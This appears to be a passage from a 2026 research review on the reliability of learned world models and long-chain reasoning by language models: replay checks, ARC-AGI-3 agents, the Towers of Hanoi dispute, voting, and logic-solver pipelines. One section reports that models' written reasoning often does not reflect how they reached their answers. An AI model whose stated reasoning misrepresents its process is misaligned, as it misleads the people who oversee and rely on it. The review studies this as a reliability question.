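*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) compares a neurosymbolic system with LeWorldModel, a neural world model. The neurosymbolic system is given the transition rules in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens next or eventually. It learns only to recognize objects such as walls, lava and buttons in images. LeWorldModel has to learn both to interpret the images and to predict what comes next. In the experiments, LeWorldModel received a reward signal at every frame, about four times as many training steps, and a new image after every five actions. The neurosymbolic system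 planned once, from the first image.

Both systems solved nearly every problem in a simple two-room world. When the agent had to press a button first to open a door, LeWorldModel's success rate fell to 37.8 percent, while the neurosymbolic system still solved most problems. In a puzzle about sliding on ice, the neurosymbolic system solved every problem within 20 moves and LeWorldModel solved 69.1 percent. When the plan had to be as short as possible, the neurosymbolic system still solved every problem, but LeWorldModel solved only 3.6 percent.

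A simple classifier trained on LeWorldModel's internal states recognized the objects in a single image as well as the neurosymbolic system did. LeWorldModel's errors built up when it predicted later states, whereas the supplied rules stayed exact. The researchers also tested a version where the door opened and closed at every step. They replaced the transition rules without retraining the network, and their system solved 94.9 percent of the problems. LeWorldModel solved 7.2 percent, but it had no information about the door's new behavior. The experiment therefore measures the value of having correct rules more than the ability to learn them, and Andreoni and colleagues warn that weaker knowledge could bring reasoning shortcuts back.

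### What "verified" means

Researchers use "correct" and "verified" for several different checks. The early paper *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) counts a program as correct if it reproduces all the recorded transitions. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program if it runs and never breaks declared conditions on a set of test states, sometimes with a second language model as a critic. They point out that these checks do not certify the rules. When a smaller model wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, although none handled every case correctly. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a planner can use a generated program immediately, but only "assuming a semantically correct" one.

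Checking a program against the record tests it only on past data. Suppose a robot starts at position 1 in a corridor and moves right four times. One program adds 1 to the position for each move. Another does the same but stops at position 5, as if there were a wall. Both programs match the record, but they predict different positions after a fifth move right.

| Position before moving right | Recorded result | Program without a wall | Program with a wall |
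|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | none | 6 | 5 |

Both programs agree with the whole record, so replaying it cannot distinguish them, but moving right from position 5 would. A safe action model would not permit that move because nobody has recorded it, whereas a program predicts a result for every state, whether or not the data support the prediction. A perfect fit is also weak evidence because the language model may have rewritten its code many times until it matched the record.

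Planning makes such gaps more dangerous, because a planner seeks out states that random play seldom reaches. Aguilar Martín (2026) measured this in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, using a chess variant on a 5-by-5 board. An added rule gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. This rule decides about 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between planners. If a rule decides a share r of random games, the probability that a test of N random games misses it is (1 − r)^N, as in the derivation of the PAC bound. For this rule, the probability is about 36 percent with 40 games, and getting it below 1 percent takes about 180.

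Aguilar Martín then ran the full loop 20 times with a description that left out the rule. In ten runs, the sample happened to contain no game that the rule decided, and nine of those programs passed the test with perfect accuracy. In the other ten runs, every program failed, as it should. With draws counted as half a win, the nine accepted programs won 34.5 percent of their games against a planner with the true rules. When both planners had the true rules, each won about half. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed and won 47.1 percent. In a separate comparison between hand-written programs that differed only in this rule, leaving it out lowered the win rate by about 9 percentage points.

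The accepted programs agreed with the real game on more than 98 percent of the states that planners visited, but the few states they got wrong were the ones that decided games, so average accuracy hid the problem even on visited states. As with Michael's chained rules, the system causes its own distribution shift, here because the planner chooses which states to visit.

Aguilar Martín gave language models from the GPT-5 family more examples of transitions in which the missing rule applied, but the models did not work out the rule, and the programs remained incorrect. The models were good at translating stated rules into code but, in these tests, not at inferring an unstated one. Such a world model can therefore be described as learned from data only to a limited extent.

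Better tests helped more. In Beacon, a small game that Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a faulty function for guessing the hidden state passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but an agent using it then lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent planner exposed four mismatches. In tic-tac-toe, a program made no error that could affect a planner on any of the 5,478 reachable states. This exhaustive check proves the program correct for planning, but it requires access to the true rules and a game small enough to list every state.

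### Coding agents on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Every experiment counts as a move. The official score, from 0 to 100, combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to people playing for the first time.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) used a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to write a Python model of each game. Supplied programs replayed every recorded action in the model and compared the results with the real screens, cell by cell. A controller repeatedly prompted the agent to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules. When the agent carried out a plan, another program compared each predicted screen with the real one and stopped at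 the first difference. The agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1 with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 games and a score of 41.3 with the earlier GPT-5.4.

These results don't show which part of the loop helped, or whether the agent needed a program at all. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) therefore compared four versions of the agent. The first only had to describe the game in words. The second added a program, the third added requests to simplify it, and the fourth added the replay check with fixed templates. The table gives their scores at two levels of reasoning effort.

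| Model and effort | Words only | With a program | With simplification | With replay check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The full version scored highest in every setting, but having to write a program didn't help on its own and lowered the score in three of the four settings. The full version beat the words-only version by at most 13 points, and by only about 2 points in the strongest setting, which could be chance because each version played each game once. The full version also used substantially more computation. Moving from the weakest to the strongest setting raised every version's score by more than 35 points, a much larger effect than any difference in design.

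The later GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level with the replay check, at about 99 percent efficiency and with fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. At maximum effort, it also completed every level when it only had to describe the games in words, using 41 percent fewer actions than people. The replay check still gave a higher score and worked at lower effort. The public games are the easier ones, and they came out before GPT-5.6 Sol, so some may have been in its training data.

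The version with words alone could still write and run short programs at any time, but it lacked a lasting model of the game that it had to keep consistent with the record. The study therefore suggests that strong language models can often do without such a model in small games, but it doesn't show that they can do without code.

Rodionov states explicitly that the replay check shows only that a program agrees with the observed transitions. The requests to simplify are meant to improve predictions of unobserved transitions, on the principle that a simpler program is more likely to generalize. In the corridor, this principle favors the program without a wall. If there is a wall, that program is wrong, and the only way to find out is to make a move.

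### A symbolic searcher with a neural partner

The preference for simple programs can also guide a search that uses no neural network. In 2026, Case and Danger tried this on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark without games, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a hidden change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. Their system, AlexNot, searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It keeps a population of candidate programs and varies them, using hand-written pattern detectors to suggest promising changes.

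AlexNot alone solved 13.33 percent of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the previous year's competition, and the combined system scored 31.53 percent on the competition's leaderboard. They conclude that the combination is better than either part. But the two scores come from different sets of tasks, so the difference between them does not measure NVARC's contribution. AlexNot can improve on NVARC's score only by solving tasks that NVARC misses. If it solves 13 percent of a set of tasks, it can add at most 13 percentage points on that set, and it adds nothing if NVARC already solves the same tasks.

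## Experiments: language models reasoning without a checker

The replay check in Rodionov's experiments compares a language model's program with recorded facts. More often, a model reasons in text and nothing outside it checks the steps. In 2008, Valiant judged it unlikely that a system built without a PAC guarantee at every stage would be accurate enough to meet the goal of *Knowledge Infusion*, which was for computers to apply commonsense knowledge as well as people do. Language models that reason in text have no such guarantee, so their results are evidence on whether he was right. The evidence is partial because most of the experiments put exact rules in the prompt, while Valiant was concerned with uncertain knowledge learned from the world.

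### Early tests

In 2023, language models had trouble with short chains of reasoning. Abulhair Saparov and He He wrote synthetic logic problems, called ProntoQA, in which they controlled the structure of each proof and could trace errors to particular steps. The proofs had at most five steps. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) notes that models of the time struggled more as proofs got deeper. Also in 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on multi-step arithmetic and puzzles in *Faith and Fate*, and accuracy fell steeply as the problems grew. Those models are obsolete, but most later studies also lengthen a problem in a controlled way until accuracy drops.

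### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known study of this type, from Apple, is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles. In one of these, the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. A simulator checked every move.

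On each puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every Hanoi puzzle with five disks (31 moves) but failed from about eight disks (255 moves). As puzzles approached the size where accuracy fell to nearly zero, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their token limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

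The model must have made more errors per move in the larger puzzles. If "almost every" means 98 percent and each move had the same independent chance of error, the model should still have solved about 85 percent of the eight-disk puzzles.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that long lists of moves can exceed output limits. At ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows the 4,095 moves of the 12-disk puzzle, but not the moves for 13 disks. The collapse came well before 13 disks, and Lawsen attributed this to models cutting their answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, nearly all the programs were correct, though there were few trials. The Towers of Hanoi is a standard programming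 exercise, so this shows that the models could write the method as a program, but not that they could carry it out.

Lawsen's other main objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three people, six or more pairs can't get across, but the original study counted the models as failing these puzzles. Lawsen also noted that the models were asked for the shortest solution to the block-stacking puzzle, which is NP-hard to find, although the simulator accepted any correct solution.

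Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. They replied that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle came after about 40 of the 255 moves. If a model stops early to save space, the moves it has already listed are still correct, so the output limit can't explain these errors. They also noted that models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

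A replication supports one side on Tower of Hanoi and the other on River Crossing. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that output limits no longer mattered. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the moves, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, and had little trouble with three pairs. The hardest cases were four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles.

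### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, suspected that the models in Apple's study could work out the right steps but made mistakes when carrying out many in a row. To test this, they removed the need to plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 to 7.

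Qwen3-32B, the best of the models in the first experiment, made almost no mistakes on the first turn. By turn 15, it had made at least one mistake in more than half of the runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The cause could be the increasing length of the text or the model's earlier mistakes in it.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a long record of earlier turns from the effect of errors in it by rewriting the record. When every earlier answer was correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers put into the record, the further accuracy at turn 100 dropped. They call this self-conditioning. It may arise because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Larger models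 of this type were no less prone to it. Because one error made the next more likely, long runs would go worse than the compounding-error argument predicts, since it assumes that errors are independent.

Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and because these models work out each turn afresh without seeing their earlier reasoning. Deleting old turns from the record also helped ordinary models, while asking them to check their own answers solved only part of the problem. The experiment counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the thinking models'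 steady accuracy doesn't show that they corrected earlier mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80 percent success. The limit was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could add no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, 80 percent success over 2,176 steps would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. But the numbers can be added in any order, so this task is easier than a chain in which each step depends on the one before.

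Small improvements per step matter a great deal for long tasks. With a constant accuracy p per step and independent errors, the length at which a model still succeeds with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of s = 50 percent, a model with 99 percent accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9 percent accuracy can complete about 693.

### A million steps by voting

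Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, returned to the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for every move. Each call receives a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. It returns the next move and the resulting position. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of the same puzzle, points out that isolating steps this way keeps errors from building up in the text the model reads.

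Isolation alone would not be enough, since a model that errs once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand errors. MAKER therefore asks for each move repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose that each vote is correct with probability p, and that all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. In any sequence of votes that the correct answer wins, it gets exactly k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping the two kinds of vote turns this into a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and multiplies its probability by ((1 − p)/p)^k. Because the factor is the same for every sequence, the correct answer wins with probability

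1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If errors at different steps are independent, the probability of completing all s steps correctly is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Error rate per vote | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | about 0% | about 0% | 34% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
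| 1 in 10 | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | 97.6% |

The lead that MAKER needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong, and set the lead, k, to 3. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The formula depends on several conditions. Someone has to divide the task into small steps, and here the researchers also supplied the strategy, so the run tested execution, not problem-solving. At each step, the correct answer must be more likely than any wrong one, or else more voting makes a wrong answer more likely to win. Errors in repeated votes on the same step must also be independent. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two runs had no errors in common. But during the full run, a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason,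 and one needed 18 rounds of votes. MAKER limits such cases by discarding answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because models often produce these when their reasoning has gone wrong.

A trial on 10,000 steps can't rule out steps where the model's most likely answer is wrong. If one step in 10,000 were like this, the trial would have a 37 percent chance of missing them all, and the full puzzle would contain about a hundred. The million-step run is strong evidence for a task whose steps are nearly uniform, as they are in this puzzle. A trial for a task with many kinds of steps would have to cover each kind.

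Voting on single steps works much better than voting on whole answers. Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains from voting on whole answers. If errors are independent, a very long answer is almost never entirely correct, so the correct answer would rarely get even one vote.

The experiment is also relevant to the dispute with Apple. As the number of disks increased, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate per move stayed about the same. A single move is therefore no harder in a large puzzle than in a small one when the model receives the position and the strategy. This suggests that the collapse came from having to track the position through a long solution.

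### Long deductions in 2026

Newer tests use logic problems with many more steps than ProntoQA. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 models with public weights, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on chains such as "If X₀ then X₁. If X₁ then X₂". The models had to say whether the last statement was true, and most were nearly perfect on chains of up to 128 steps. But the correct answer was "True" in all of these problems, so a model that always says "True" would score 100 percent, and the high scores don't show whether the models followed the chains.

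Al-Negheimish and colleagues avoided this problem in ProLoNg, a benchmark of 2,400 questions, by making half of the queries unprovable. Each problem is a Prolog program of facts and rules, such as "p(X, Y) holds if q(Y, X) and s(X) hold", and the model has to say whether a query follows. The researchers made queries unprovable by altering one fact that the proof needs. Most rules have several conditions, each of which may need its own rule, so a proof of depth 22 involves far more than 22 steps. A typical program at that depth has 62,000 tokens, and every rule and fact in it is necessary. A Prolog interpreter answers queries on even the largest programs in half a second.

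Random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, stayed highly accurate up to depth 16 and fell to 67 percent at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate until depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. Several models were close to chance beyond depth 10. Most models answered "unprovable" more often as the problems got deeper. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave this answer for 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, so its answers barely depended on whether a proof existed. When these models couldn't find a proof, they answered that none existed, often wrongly, instead of abstaining.

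Deeper problems are also longer, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second test to separate the two effects. They asked four models questions of different depths about the same programs, which had about 2,600 tokens. Greater depth reduced average accuracy from 85.5 percent for looking up a single fact to 68.3 percent at depth 10. Length also reduced accuracy, since looking up a fact in a program of 133 tokens had succeeded 99.1 percent of the time.

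*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found a similar decline in six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, as the depth of logic problems rose from 4 to 32. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for the study on problems of the same kind still solved 40 percent of them at depth 28. Only one of the six larger models, with 397 billion parameters, did as well. Training on the same source as the test made up for a hundredfold difference in size, but this doesn't show that the smaller model would do as well on other kinds of problems. Neither study includes GPT-6 or other models of that generation, so the newest models may fail only at much greater depths.

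### Changed, irrelevant and contradictory premises

Real problems don't come with exactly the premises a proof needs. When Islam and colleagues added up to 128 irrelevant rules to a four-step chain, only some models became less accurate. Contradictions reduced accuracy far more. Each contradictory problem had a chain of five rules leading from X₀ to X₅, plus a premise that X₂ was false, and the graders accepted only "Indeterminate" as the answer. Models without training in long reasoning scored almost zero, and reasoning models did better but remained unreliable.

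The low scores are hard to interpret. The prompt contained no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is also defensible. A model that always answers "True" would get the same pattern of scores, perfect on the clean chains and zero on the contradictions.

Other studies rewrite problems that models can already solve. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the presentation of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, in 13 ways without changing their content. GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent. The accuracy of some models with public weights fell to zero on certain changes. Scores on the original problems alone would not have led one to expect such a difference among leading models.

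*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) cites earlier findings that accuracy drops when someone changes a problem's numbers, adds an irrelevant clause or makes the problem unsolvable. It tests whether a model's correct answer stays correct after rewrites that should not change the answer. Among four models with public weights, two models had results for the same problem in 20 cases, and they agreed every time. If different models fail on the same rewritten problems, their errors are not independent, and a vote among them offers less protection than MAKER's formula predicts.

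False information can also enter partway through a task. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) altered the data or statistical evidence that eight models were using in multi-step scientific tasks. Their accuracy fell by 34 to 53 percentage points, but their measured progress through the task fell by less than 4, so a person watching that progress would have had little sign that anything was wrong. Classical soundness does not protect against this either, because it assumes that the premises are true.

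### Proofs in ordinary language

Most tests of mathematical reasoning check only the final answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this can give a model full credit for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. Grading whole proofs avoids this problem but takes experts' time.

*AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) tested how well models write and check advanced proofs. Leading models struggled to write rigorous proofs, especially at doctoral level, and missed critical errors when checking. Models that were better at writing proofs were not always better at checking them. These results are no longer a good guide to what AI can prove, since OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis three months later. But that proof passed the proof checker Lean, so it doesn't show how often a model's unchecked proofs in ordinary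 language are correct.

Developers increasingly use language models to grade such proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared six models' grades with those of human graders on proofs of competition problems. The smaller models were at most about 10 percent less accurate than the leading ones, but up to 25 percent less consistent when regrading the same proof. The wording of the prompt affected every model's accuracy. A set of specialized prompts raised the smaller models' accuracy by up to 9.1 percent, and with it Qwen3.5-35B did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because their grades depend on the prompt's wording, language models are a weak substitute for a fixed rule of inference, although repeated grading can reduce the inconsistency.

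### Task length and Valiant's estimate

Outside puzzles, AI systems now complete long pieces of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured this for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes successfully half of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software-related tasks, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check.

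If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the formula for H implies that a model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 23 minutes. In programming tasks, models can also catch some mistakes by running their code. Results are weaker where such feedback is missing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

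Valiant's 2008 estimate looks too pessimistic as a forecast of performance. The additive bound guarantees 95 percent accuracy over a chain of a hundred rules if each rule errs at most once in 2,000 uses. GPT-5's error rate on additions is well below that, at about one in 10,000, and nobody had proved a PAC guarantee for it. Models that complete a day's work half of the time must also get many uncertain judgments right.

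The experiments support Valiant's estimate better as a warning about reliability in new conditions. Models with similar scores on the original AIME problems differed widely when the presentation changed, and only testing revealed which ones would fail. The million-step run also came closer to Valiant's prescription than an ordinary chain of thought does. Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rate of a single step, calculated how low it had to be for the whole task, and added enough votes to reach that rate. They had no guarantee from learning theory, but they controlled the error at every stage. None of these experiments measures how accurately a model chains a hundred uncertain commonsense rules, the subject of Valiant's estimate.

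### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A language model's answer may not come from the steps in its written chain of thought. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), that found discrepancies between reasoning models' written thoughts and their final answers.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues could check the reasoning behind "unprovable" answers in ProLoNg because they knew which fact they had altered to make each query unprovable. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times, but it named the altered fact in only 34 of these answers. It blamed other facts that were provable in 21, gave a vague or incomplete argument in 15, and gave no reasons in 14. OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the full version may have been better. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro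 shows its full reasoning, and it named the altered fact in just 11 percent of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers. GPT-5.5 itself judged most of the explanations for this analysis, and the researchers checked a tenth of its judgments by hand.

A more direct test is to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) did this with models that analyze chess positions. Altering the steps changed the answers much more in a model trained with checks on its intermediate reasoning than in one trained without them. Training can therefore make answers depend more on the written steps, which also makes errors in those steps more likely to affect the answer.

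Checking a complete proof doesn't require knowing how the model found the answer. If every step is valid, the conclusion follows, even if the model found the answer in some other way and wrote the proof afterward. But the checker will reject correct answers that come with bad reasons. A checker that accepted GPT-5.5's "unprovable" answers only when they named the altered fact would have rejected 50 of the 84 correct ones.

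Most chains of thought are not complete proofs, and people often read them to judge whether to trust the model on the next problem. That judgment depends on whether the model used the steps to reach its answer. If the steps are sound but the answer came from a guess or a familiar pattern, the model may fail on a similar problem where the pattern doesn't fit, and the reader could not have foreseen this from the chain. Checking each step also can't reveal an influence on the answer that the model never wrote down.

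## Experiments: language models paired with logic solvers

The steps in a language model's chain of thought may not be what produced its answer. Developers can ensure that the steps shown produce the answer by having the model translate the question into logic and a solver derive the answer. A solver is a program that applies fixed, correct rules to formal statements, so its conclusion follows from those statements. But the model's translation may not mean the same as the original text.

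Suppose a club's rules say "Only members may vote", and Ann is a member who is still too young to vote. The correct translation of the rule is

for all x: MayVote(x) ⇒ Member(x)

A model might reverse it and write "all members may vote" instead:

for all x: Member(x) ⇒ MayVote(x)

The solver derives MayVote(Ann) from the second version and Member(Ann). The derivation is valid, but the conclusion is false. If it is given the correct version instead, it derives nothing about whether Ann may vote. The solver guarantees that the conclusion follows from the translated premises, but the translation itself may be wrong.

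A translation can fail in three ways. The code may not run, perhaps because of a missing bracket, and the system detects this immediately. The code may run but mean something different from the text, as with Ann, without producing an error message. Or the code may lack background knowledge that the text leaves unstated. A literal translation of the question about Aristotle's coffee machine doesn't include when Aristotle lived, so the solver can't answer the question.

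Three systems from 2023 established the approach. Logic-LM has a language model translate a problem into a symbolic program and revise it if the solver reports an error. LINC has the model write several translations into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and takes a majority vote on the solver's answers. SatLM has the model state a problem's constraints and passes them to a satisfiability solver. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) notes that Logic-LM improved results on several benchmarks, but that a solver cannot make up for an unfaithful translation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that small translation errors can severely affect the result. Error messages mainly reveal code that doesn't run. Voting removes only mistakes that most translations don't share, so if most of LINC's translations reversed the voting rule, the majority answer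 would repeat the error.

### Code that runs and code that is right

The accuracy of a solver pipeline is the product of two numbers:

accuracy = (share of translations that run) × (share of those that give the right answer)

Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, used this split to compare four formal languages on seven language models. Average accuracy on two sets of artificial logic problems was 45.8 percent with Pyke (a language of if-then rules), 53.9 percent with answer set programming, and 60.4 and 65.3 percent with two notations for first-order logic. The difference between the two notations is within the margin of error, but both clearly did better than Pyke. Answer set programs ran comparatively often, so measuring only whether code runs would have overrated that language.

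Small models gained the most from the solver. GPT-4o-mini's best score rose from 84 percent with chain of thought to 100 percent with first-order logic, while the best score of the much larger DeepSeek-V3 rose from 99.8 to 100 percent. These figures favor the solver somewhat, because the best score for each formal language came from eight prompt styles and chain of thought had only one. GPT-4o-mini averaged only about 73 percent with first-order logic across the prompt styles.

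Models also write some languages better because they have seen more of them. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) found that GPT-4o made many more syntax errors in Prolog than in Python. Showing GPT-4o one worked example that turned each sentence of a problem into one statement of code raised its score on logic grid puzzles from 28.9 to 58.8 percent with Prolog and from 38.1 to 71.7 percent with Python.

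When a small model translates puzzles for a solver, many of its errors can be in code that runs but is wrong. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 120 puzzles about the order of up to seven items. With a plain solver pipeline, 60.8 percent of the translations ran and 27.5 percent gave the right answer, so fewer than half of the programs that ran were right. They then added a program that compared each constraint with the words it came from and repaired certain common errors, such as "A before B" written as "B before A". With these repairs, 98.3 percent of the translations ran and 93.3 percent were right.

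A reversed "before" is the same kind of mistake as the reversed voting rule. The program could repair it because the puzzles use only a few relations, such as "before" and "after", whose direction is easy to read from the text. The model solved 31.7 percent of the puzzles in text, but Ramírez and Alvarez limited those answers to 128 tokens while allowing translations up to 1,280, so the comparison probably understates how well it could solve them in text. The repaired pipeline used about 703 tokens and 11 seconds per puzzle, compared with 259 tokens and under 4 seconds for a direct answer.

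### Reworded problems and missing knowledge

A solver's output doesn't depend on what words mean, so changing the nouns in a problem should affect a solver less than a language model. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, tested this on 81 problems in which other researchers had replaced key nouns with implausible ones without changing the logic. They compared chain of thought with LINC, which translated each problem ten times. The table gives accuracy in percent.

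| Model | Text, original | Text, reworded | LINC, original | LINC, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7 | 61.7 | 60.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 72.8 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9 | 90.1 | 70.4 | 74.1 |

When the problems were reworded, LINC's accuracy never fell by more than 5 points, while chain of thought lost about 20 points or more with two of the models. But chain of thought was still more accurate with every model. On a larger set of 204 problems from the same source, FOLIO, having the model reason about each sentence before translating it raised LINC's accuracy with all five models, though LINC still did worse than chain of thought.

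A stronger model got the opposite result on FOLIO. In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on 203 problems whose labels the researchers had checked. It scored 73.9 percent when it reasoned in text and 86.7 percent when it wrote code for the solver Z3. Most of the gain came from the 61 problems with false conclusions, where, by the reported totals, text reasoning got 27 right and the solver pipeline got 47. Small models may therefore have done badly with LINC because they translate problems into logic badly, rather than because these problems don't suit a solver.

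A solver can't complete a proof if the text leaves out a fact the proof needs, however well the given sentences are translated. In tests by He and Wang, GPT-4o scored 81.8 percent on EntailmentBank when reasoning in text but only 27.4 percent through Prolog. The benchmark requires connecting facts into a tree that supports a conclusion, and its wording often leaves small linking rules unstated. A model reasoning in text can fill such gaps implicitly, but a solver can't. Pipelines could ask the model to add the missing rules, but these would come from the model itself, with no source text to check them against. This limits how well solver pipelines can handle the commonsense reasoning that interests Valiant.

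### How the solver's advantage has changed

On problems that require a long search, older models did much better with a solver than by reasoning in text. On He and Wang's grid puzzles, GPT-4o scored 71.7 percent with a solver and 28.2 percent in text. On the hardest puzzles, it scored 62.1 percent with a solver and 8.9 percent in text.

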